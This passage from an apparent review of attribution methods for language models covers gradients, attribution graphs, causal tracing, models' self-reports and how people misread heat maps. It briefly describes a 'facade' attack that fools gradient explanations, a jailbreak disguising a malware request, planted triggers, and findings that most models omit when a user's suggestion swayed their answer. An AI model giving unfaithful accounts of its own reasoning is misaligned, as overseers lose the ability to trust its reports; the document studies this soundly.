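The target is the log probability of "Austin", and the baseline is Oakland and "abbreviation". Ablation gives "Dallas" a score of log(0.80/0.04) = 3.0 and "capital" a score of log(0.80/0.02) = 3.7. Their Shapley values are 1.8 and 2.5. These scores are the same for both models because the formulas use only the four probabilities in the table.

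The argument has two premises:

- The scores depend only on which outputs the model gives for which inputs.
- Different processes can produce the same outputs for the same inputs.

If both are true, nobody can work out from the scores which process a model used.

Ablation and Shapley values meet the first premise because they are calculated from outputs alone. For gradients, it follows from the chain rule. Suppose a network computes an intermediate quantity *h* from the input *x*, and then the output *f* from *h*. The backward pass multiplies the slope of *f* with respect to *h* by the slope of *h* with respect to *x*:

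$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The result is the slope of the whole function, and it would be the same if the network had used a different intermediate quantity. Integrated gradients add up such slopes, so they can't distinguish the two processes either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom (2023) notes in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, but the argument here doesn't depend on uniqueness.

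The second premise is easier to question, because in practice a lookup table and a two-step process would probably differ on some prompts. If a prompt said that Texas had moved its capital to Houston, a two-step model might change its answer for every city in Texas, while a table of cities might not. Such prompts could help tell the two processes apart. But ablation and Shapley values for the original prompt use only a few altered versions of it, so two models that agree on those versions get the same scores, even if they disagree on other prompts.

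### Methods that use the inside of the network

Gradient methods, which send a signal back through every layer, capture some information that the outputs don't. They measure how the output changes very close to the actual input, including at points between word embeddings that match no text. This information may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. For instance, adding 0.01 × sin(1000*x*) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

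*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a way to exploit this gap. An attacker trains a small "facade" network to treat all possible answers alike but to have large gradients on words the attacker chooses, then adds its output to the original model's. The original model is meant to control the predictions while the facade controls the gradients. An analyst who computed gradients for the combined model would then see large values on the attacker's chosen words.

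The objection is stronger for layer-wise relevance propagation, which Tan and colleagues used to study wrong answers, and for the similar method DeepLIFT. Both methods use finite changes at each layer instead of slopes, and finite changes don't generally obey the chain rule, so the scores can differ between networks that compute the same function.

Networks A and B both compute how far *x* exceeds 1 + *y*, or 0 if it doesn't, where *y* is never negative. Network A sets any negative *x* to 0, subtracts 1 and *y*, and sets any negative result to 0. Network B subtracts 1 from *x* and sets any negative result to 0, then subtracts *y* and again sets any negative result to 0. Both networks output 0 at the baseline (0,0) and 1 at the input (3,1).

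In network A, the sum before the final cut-off rises from −1 to 1. This rise of 2 changes the output by only 1, so a DeepLIFT-type method halves each contribution. In network B, the corresponding sum rises from 0 to 1, so the method counts each contribution in full.

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Finite changes, network A | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Finite changes, network B | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |

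Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on the network's construction a defect. They see no good reason for the scores to differ between two networks that compute the same function, even though separate training runs can give those networks different weights. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) likewise warns that such scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

Someone who wants to know how the networks reach their outputs might welcome the different scores for A and B, but couldn't tell from a score of 2 instead of 1.5 that network B subtracts the 1 earlier. The method gives one number for each input and none for intermediate steps.

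### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so no input score can show whether the model used it.

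Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this step with an attribution graph. Its nodes include the model's internal features, and its links are estimates of how strongly one node influences another. They built it roughly as follows:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each token position. It has 30 million internal features, few of which are active at any one time. Single neurons would be harder to interpret, because one neuron often has several unrelated roles.
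2. They ran the prompt and kept the model's attention pattern (how much each token draws on the others) fixed. They also added correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the second network failed to reproduce.
3. They calculated the links. A link's strength is the activity of the internal feature where it starts times a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight towards an "Austin" feature is 0.5, the link contributes 2 to the input of the "Austin" feature.
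4. They removed the nodes and links with little influence on the output.
5. They labelled the remaining internal features by looking at texts in which each is active, and grouped those with related meanings by hand.

For the Dallas prompt, the features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". The features for "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the "Texas" features both supported "Austin". Other links ran from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas", so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

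The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the result by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

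The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found by using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence for an intermediate step, since swapping the state features should not produce the capital of California if the model linked Dallas directly to Austin.

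The experiment doesn't show how much of the usual probability of "Austin" comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes further than removing it. The model may never be in such a state on ordinary text, and deleting words from a sentence has a similar weakness. Setting the "Texas" features to zero and measuring how probable "Austin" remained would give a better, though still imperfect, estimate of the shortcut's share.

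In a medical example, the prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure and pain on the upper right side of her abdomen. The model was asked which other symptom to check for and chose visual disturbances. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't name, and the strongest links to them came from the features for pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The phrase "30 weeks" might have had a high input score, but that score couldn't have shown which diagnosis connected the phrase to the answer.

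A researcher could study the model's association between lawyers and golf in the same way. If features for wealth were active between "lawyer" and "golf", suppressing them should make the model less likely to produce "golf". If the probability stayed the same, the association would not depend on those features, at least for that prompt.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are its successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small part of what the model does. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), gives several reasons for these limits.

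The imitation is imperfect. In a test on a smaller research model, the largest version of the imitation picked the same next token as the original for half of the prompts. The test left out the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The error nodes correct the difference on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them or trace where their influence comes from. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

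With the corrections in place, the imitation and the original have identical outputs on the prompt being studied. But by the equal-functions argument, the imitation might reach those outputs in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked whether the links predict the effects of changing the original model. The estimated influence of one internal feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. Predictions for the next layer were reasonably good, but the errors grew considerably over later layers.

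Keeping the attention pattern fixed hides another part of the process. When given three options for the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

In some cases, we might learn more from a simple ablation than from the graph. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the earlier "Aunt" that helps the model find it. Replacing that earlier "Aunt" with "Uncle" should make "Sally" less likely, which would show that the word matters.

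A graph also normally includes only active features, so it can miss cases where the important step was suppressing a feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and these seem to be active by default in conversations. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name suppress the declining features, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown person, Michael Batkin.

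Finally, people decide what the features mean, and they can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made several mistakes even for addition, where they could check a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They at first concluded from example texts that one feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A label such as "wealth" or "masculine" would be harder to check. The work is also slow. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test the result.

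The 2026 studies give more reason for caution. Tan and colleagues' graphs left many mathematics errors unexplained, and some high-scoring internal features in *LLM Forensics* didn't control the planted trigger. A graph is therefore most useful for generating hypotheses to test on the original model.

### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

Attribution scores can also help find which part of a network matters for an output. Sarti and colleagues, in addition to studying gender in translation, used Inseq to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They compared their results with those of causal tracing, a slower method that Meng and colleagues had applied to the same model in 2022.

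In causal tracing, the researcher first runs the model normally and stores its internal states. The researcher then runs it again with the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" corrupted, which makes "Paris" less likely, restores the stored state at one layer and token, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. In an invented example where corruption lowers the probability of "Paris" from 60 to 5 per cent and restoring a state raises it to 35 per cent, that state has an effect of 30 percentage points.

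Sarti and colleagues contrasted the correct answer with a wrong one, such as Paris with Rome. They computed the gradient of this contrast with respect to the model's internal states and multiplied it by the states' values. This scores each token position at each layer, rather than the words at the input.

Averaged over 1,000 factual statements, the scores produced a map that closely matched the one from causal tracing. Causal tracing had found two important places. One was at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower", in the early and middle layers. The other, less surprisingly, was at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, just before the model gives its answer.

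The new method needs one forward and one backward pass per statement. Causal tracing needs a separate run for each state it restores, so covering all 48 layers for a ten-token statement takes 480 runs.

However, the faster method doesn't have causal tracing's guarantee, as Sarti and colleagues acknowledge. Causal tracing changes a state and measures the result. Multiplying a gradient by a state's value only estimates what would happen if that state were zero, assuming the slope stays the same all the way to zero. This estimate can fail badly, as the plain gradient does under the rule "lawyer or Florida".

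The match between the two maps is also limited evidence because it concerns averages. Two methods could both show that facts generally depend on the last token of the subject, yet identify different layers for most individual facts. Sarti and colleagues describe the agreement but give no figure for it. Correlating the two methods' scores separately for each of the 1,000 statements would be a stricter test.

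Sarti and colleagues suggest that such scores can guide model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested a similar assumption about causal tracing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the tracing results did not help them choose the best layer to edit, and that they could change facts by editing layers that tracing had not identified.

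Even so, causal tracing may be measuring its effects correctly. Restoring a state shows that it carries enough information to bring back "Paris". An edit only has to override that information, which may be possible at many layers. So even a method that correctly finds a state involved in recalling a fact may not show where to intervene, and an approximation of that method that needs less compute can't be expected to do better.

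### What models report about their own answers

A simpler approach is to ask the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In the attribution graph, however, one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that it ends in 5, and the two together gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do it.

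Ablation couldn't have shown which method the model used, because both numbers affect the answer either way. But if a model's explanation is that it relied on a certain piece of information, anyone can test that by removing the information and asking again.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026). They gave models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, together with a user's suggested answer, right or wrong. They asked each model to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

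To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present and at most once in the repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer with the suggestion present, or gave it at least three times in the repeats. They left out cases where the model gave it exactly twice in the repeats.

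This test is a form of ablation that records whether the answer changes instead of measuring a log probability. A suggestion that raises the probability of an answer from 80 to 99 per cent has a positive ablation score of 0.21 but will usually count as non-influential. The labels are uncertain for borderline questions. If the model follows a suggestion but would have given the same answer half the time without it, four repeats will label the suggestion influential in 31 per cent of such cases and non-influential in another 31 per cent, by chance. Such cases may not be common, since human annotators questioned only 8 of 100 labels in a sample of errors.

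A model can make two kinds of error. It can omit a suggestion that was influential, or name one that wasn't. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. These are some of the results for 1,708 questions:

| Model | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions named | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
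| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven frontier models tested, and nine of the eleven omitted at least 69 per cent of the influential suggestions. But influential suggestions were rare. Depending on the model, they made up 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of the wrong suggestions on trivia and 3.1 to 11.8 per cent on misconceptions.

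A model that accurately reports the influence of one kind of information may not do so for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8 per cent of the influential user suggestions. When the suggested answer appeared as an answer key in the system prompt, the model named the key in 92 per cent of influential cases and made no false attributions, but there were only 40 such cases.

### Training a model to report influence

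The last row of the table shows the effect of a training method that Zhou and colleagues call CREDIT. A model answers many questions with supplied information. The researchers run the removal test on each answer and rewrite only the last line of the reply, so that it correctly states whether the information influenced the answer. They then train the model on these corrected replies. On a separate test set of 105 trivia questions, balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90.

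Learning the format of the corrected lines isn't enough to produce the improvement, since balanced accuracy was 0.50 when the researchers shuffled those lines among the examples. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but was still 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part a user sees.

But a model could also score well by naming the suggestion whenever its answer matches it. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The rule scores only 0.50 on answers that agree with the suggestion, so the results for those answers are more informative. On them, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, which still leaves many errors.

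The training transferred to some new kinds of information. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.24 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and by 0.11 when the user claimed to be an expert, but it hardly changed for notes in the system prompt. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search results (from 0.72 to 0.53) because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

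The removal test also has a weakness that would affect both the training and the evaluation. Suppose a user and a retrieved document suggest the same wrong answer, and either alone is enough to make the model give it. As with "lawyer or Florida", removing only one changes nothing, so the test labels both as non-influential. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several pieces of information, but these pointed to different answers. To detect the influence of sources that agree, the test would also have to remove them together.

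Even an accurate report wouldn't prove that the model has access to its own internal process, because it might have learned that suggestions tend to have more influence on obscure questions than on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects, and say that evidence of introspection would require cases where the influence can't be predicted from the supplied information. Researchers could look for such cases by training a second model on the same questions, suggestions and answers to predict when the first model had been influenced. If the first model's reports were no more accurate than these predictions, they would not be evidence of introspection.

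## How people read highlighted words

Attribution scores often appear as a heat map, a text in which words with higher scores have a darker background. Even if the scores are right, a reader can misjudge how high a score is, or read it correctly and draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. Researchers have studied both mistakes, but mostly with classifiers rather than models that write text.

### Longer words look more important

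Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read highlight colours accurately. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews each and told them that a model had classified the reviews as positive or negative. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each review was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers coloured the words at random rather than with a model, so a word's length and meaning were unrelated to its score. If the ratings still varied with word length, the variation had to come from the readers.

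They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new participants and integrated gradients from a real classifier. The table lists the properties that had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
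| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Place in the series of 150 sentences | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the score within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Frequency of the word | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the map as intended. In the first study its test statistic was 729, and no other property's exceeded 5. The distortions from other properties were small by comparison, but 14 of the 26 tests for them were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The effects that appeared in only one study are less certain.

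In English, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer word looks more important because its coloured box is bigger. In German, a capital first letter raised the rating by 0.41 on the model's underlying scale, or about 1.5 times the odds of a higher rating.

The effect of a word's meaning is more worrying for anyone looking for learned associations. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colours justified, which suggests that people were partly rating how much they themselves would have used each word to judge the review. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were unsure why a full stop would matter. But a model can depend on punctuation, and a heat map is most useful when it shows readers something they didn't expect.

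### The influence of neighbouring words

Many names and phrases span several words, and a heat map may colour each word differently. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues asked whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and analysed ratings from two experiments, one with 64 people who saw random scores and one with 36 who saw Shapley values. Word length affected the ratings in both.

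In the experiment with random scores, people's rating of a word's importance depended partly on the score of the word to its left. If the two words formed a phrase, the rating moved towards the left word's score, so a darkly highlighted "New" made "York" seem more important. If the words were unrelated, the rating moved away from that score.

The evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings is stronger than the evidence about the direction of the effect. Of the four neighbour effects tested with random scores, the one for an unrelated word on the left was clearly significant (p = 0.002), two were borderline (p = 0.038 and 0.049), and one was absent. With Shapley values, the word on the right influenced ratings within a phrase, but the direction varied. Jacovi and colleagues call their study a "proof of existence" and don't claim that the same effects occur in every setting.

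Treating "Palm Coast" as one feature with one colour avoids the problem within the name, though surrounding words could still affect how people read it.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with an ordinary heat map, 50 with a bar chart and 50 with corrected colours. In the bar chart, every word had a bar of the same width, separate from the text. To correct the colours, the researchers used the first study's ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker.

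The bar chart removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours replaced the word-length effect with a different, equally strong distortion, but they stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment. Most of the other biases remained with both remedies. People still judged scores relative to the rest of the sentence when they used the bar chart, although Schuff and colleagues had expected it to prevent this because each bar has a visible minimum and maximum.

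Both remedies also shifted the ratings overall. Compared with the heat map, bars roughly halved the odds of a higher rating, and corrected colours roughly tripled them. No shade has a single correct rating from 1 to 7, so neither shift is a mistake in itself, but people who use different displays can't easily compare their impressions.

Another drawback of corrected colours is that two words with the same score can get different shades because one is longer, so a reader cannot recover the score from the colour. Bars are safer, and printing the score beside each bar would mean readers don't have to judge its height.

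### Data scientists and rearranged charts

Experts also misread attribution displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools to examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One tool displays Shapley values, and the other displays a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

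The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Four of the 11 questioned the spike. Another said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

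Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Compared with those who saw the real charts, these participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but just as confident in the explanations. One described a rearranged chart as a story about an educated, married, full-time worker and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

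Few participants knew what the scores meant. Only 5.6 per cent accurately described the score axis in the chart for a single prediction, and 16.4 per cent described it partly. Another 23.4 per cent repeated the axis label, and the remaining 54.6 per cent didn't understand the chart. All of them had access to a tutorial, so publishing a study's baseline and assumptions may not be enough for readers to take them into account.

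About two thirds of participants considered the model ready for use, whether or not the names had been rearranged. This is weaker evidence of overtrust than it seems, because the models were about 90 per cent accurate and some participants relied on accuracy figures rather than the charts. Participants with more experience of machine learning were more cautious. The study used tabular data, and the results could differ for text, where readers can compare the scores with their own understanding of a sentence.

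### Why convincing explanations need a separate test

People can come up with an explanation that fits even a rearranged chart, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, they rule out three kinds of evidence for faithfulness.

One argument against relying on people's opinions to judge whether a heat map matches the model is that anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map.

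They also reject comparing explanations with words that people have marked as important. Those marks show what a model *should* use, but an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong. For example, if a classifier in the controlled tests depends entirely on the planted token "#0", a perfectly faithful method highlights "#0", which no reader would mark in a film review. The method would have no overlap with the human marks, so a developer who chose methods by overlap would discard it.

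The third kind of evidence is better performance by the people who use the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, so is someone who accepts every answer. Someone who accepts only the answers with sensible-looking highlights makes no mistakes, even though the highlights contain no information about which words the model used.

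By this argument, the 83 per cent overlap between the words readers marked and a translation model's highest-scoring words shows only that those words look sensible to people.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning text, supports the view that people can't tell how important text is by reading it. The researchers had models continue their solutions to mathematics problems 50 times from each step, to measure how much the step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, two steps both begin with "Alternatively" and suggest checking for an error. One left the chance unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Sufficiently capable language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the precision of the measurements would allow,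 though human judges might do better.

Plausibility and faithfulness can still go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them for explanations that models write in words. GPT-4o rated the plausibility, and the sample was small. The correlation is also across models, and larger models tended to give better explanations. It therefore doesn't show that a given model's more convincing explanations are more faithful.

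In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because it rewards explanations for persuading people. This seems right if plausibility replaces faithfulness as the goal. But people still need to be able to read a faithful explanation, and bar charts are an attempt to help them.

### Expecting a stereotype

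Suppose an analyst suspects that a model associates men with golf. They compute scores for the prompt about Dave, see a positive score for "His", and report a gender stereotype. The score is small enough that the choice of baseline person could have produced it, but the analyst sees no reason to look further because the score was calculated correctly and the stereotype is believable.

If the score had been negative, the same analyst might have suspected the baseline, changed it and tried again. This is confirmation bias, the habit of checking unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones, and it can make noise look like a finding. If the sign of each score is as random as a coin toss, an analyst who makes up to three attempts, stopping at the first positive score, will find one 87.5 per cent of the time.

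On the other hand, expecting a result doesn't make it false. Stereotypes are common in the text that models learn from, so an analyst has good reason to look for them. When a test finds the expected pattern, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to find it if the association didn't exist. The table compares three tests for an analyst who starts out 50 per cent sure. The rates are invented, except that the chance of a false positive in the second row follows from the first:

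| Test | Positive if the association exists | Positive if it doesn't | Probability of the association after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of one score | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Up to three scores, stopping at the first positive one | 99.9% | 87.5% | 53% |
| Many matched names, with a threshold set in advance | 90% | 5% | 95% |

The second analyst learned less than the first despite doing more work. The third got exactly the result they expected, but it is still strong evidence because the test would probably have failed if there were no association.

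### Studies with generative models

Studies of how people read attribution scores for language models' answers appear to be scarce. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports one, using a tool that lets people choose which words of a prompt to group into a feature. Ten people used it to create explanations, and four experts compared these with two automatic explanations of the same outputs. Averaged over five kinds of task, the experts found the human-made explanation the most helpful in 64 per cent of comparisons, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Four experts is a very small sample, and the study measured their preferences, not whether they understood the model correctly.

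The paper also includes a case that shows how a user's expectations can influence an explanation. A model correctly advised a customer who doesn't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. The two sentences containing these facts had the highest scores. To find out whether the model had used the exact phrases, the user divided the sentences into smaller pieces, saw high scores on the expected phrases, and concluded that the model had reasoned correctly. The scores can't support that conclusion because they don't show how the model combined the two facts.

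Boyle and colleagues display the results of deletion and insertion tests beside the scores to counter confirmation bias. In the restaurant case, the faithfulness measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the user divided the sentences into phrases. This check could have failed, so it adds some evidence that the phrases mattered. But some of the rise may be due to the smaller size of the pieces, since deleting a short phrase removes fewer words than deleting the whole sentence.

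*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a newer tool that explains the heat map in prose. A language model receives an image of the map and a summary of the most influential tokens, then writes the explanation. Readers no longer have to judge shades of colour, but a fluent explanation could add a motive or a stereotype that the scores don't contain.

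A better test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with image classifiers in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. For the golf example, researchers could show people the scores for several prompts and then ask whether replacing "lawyer" with "teacher" in a new prompt would make golf less likely. They could also give the same scores to a simple program. If the program predicted well and the people didn't, the problem would be in how people read the scores.
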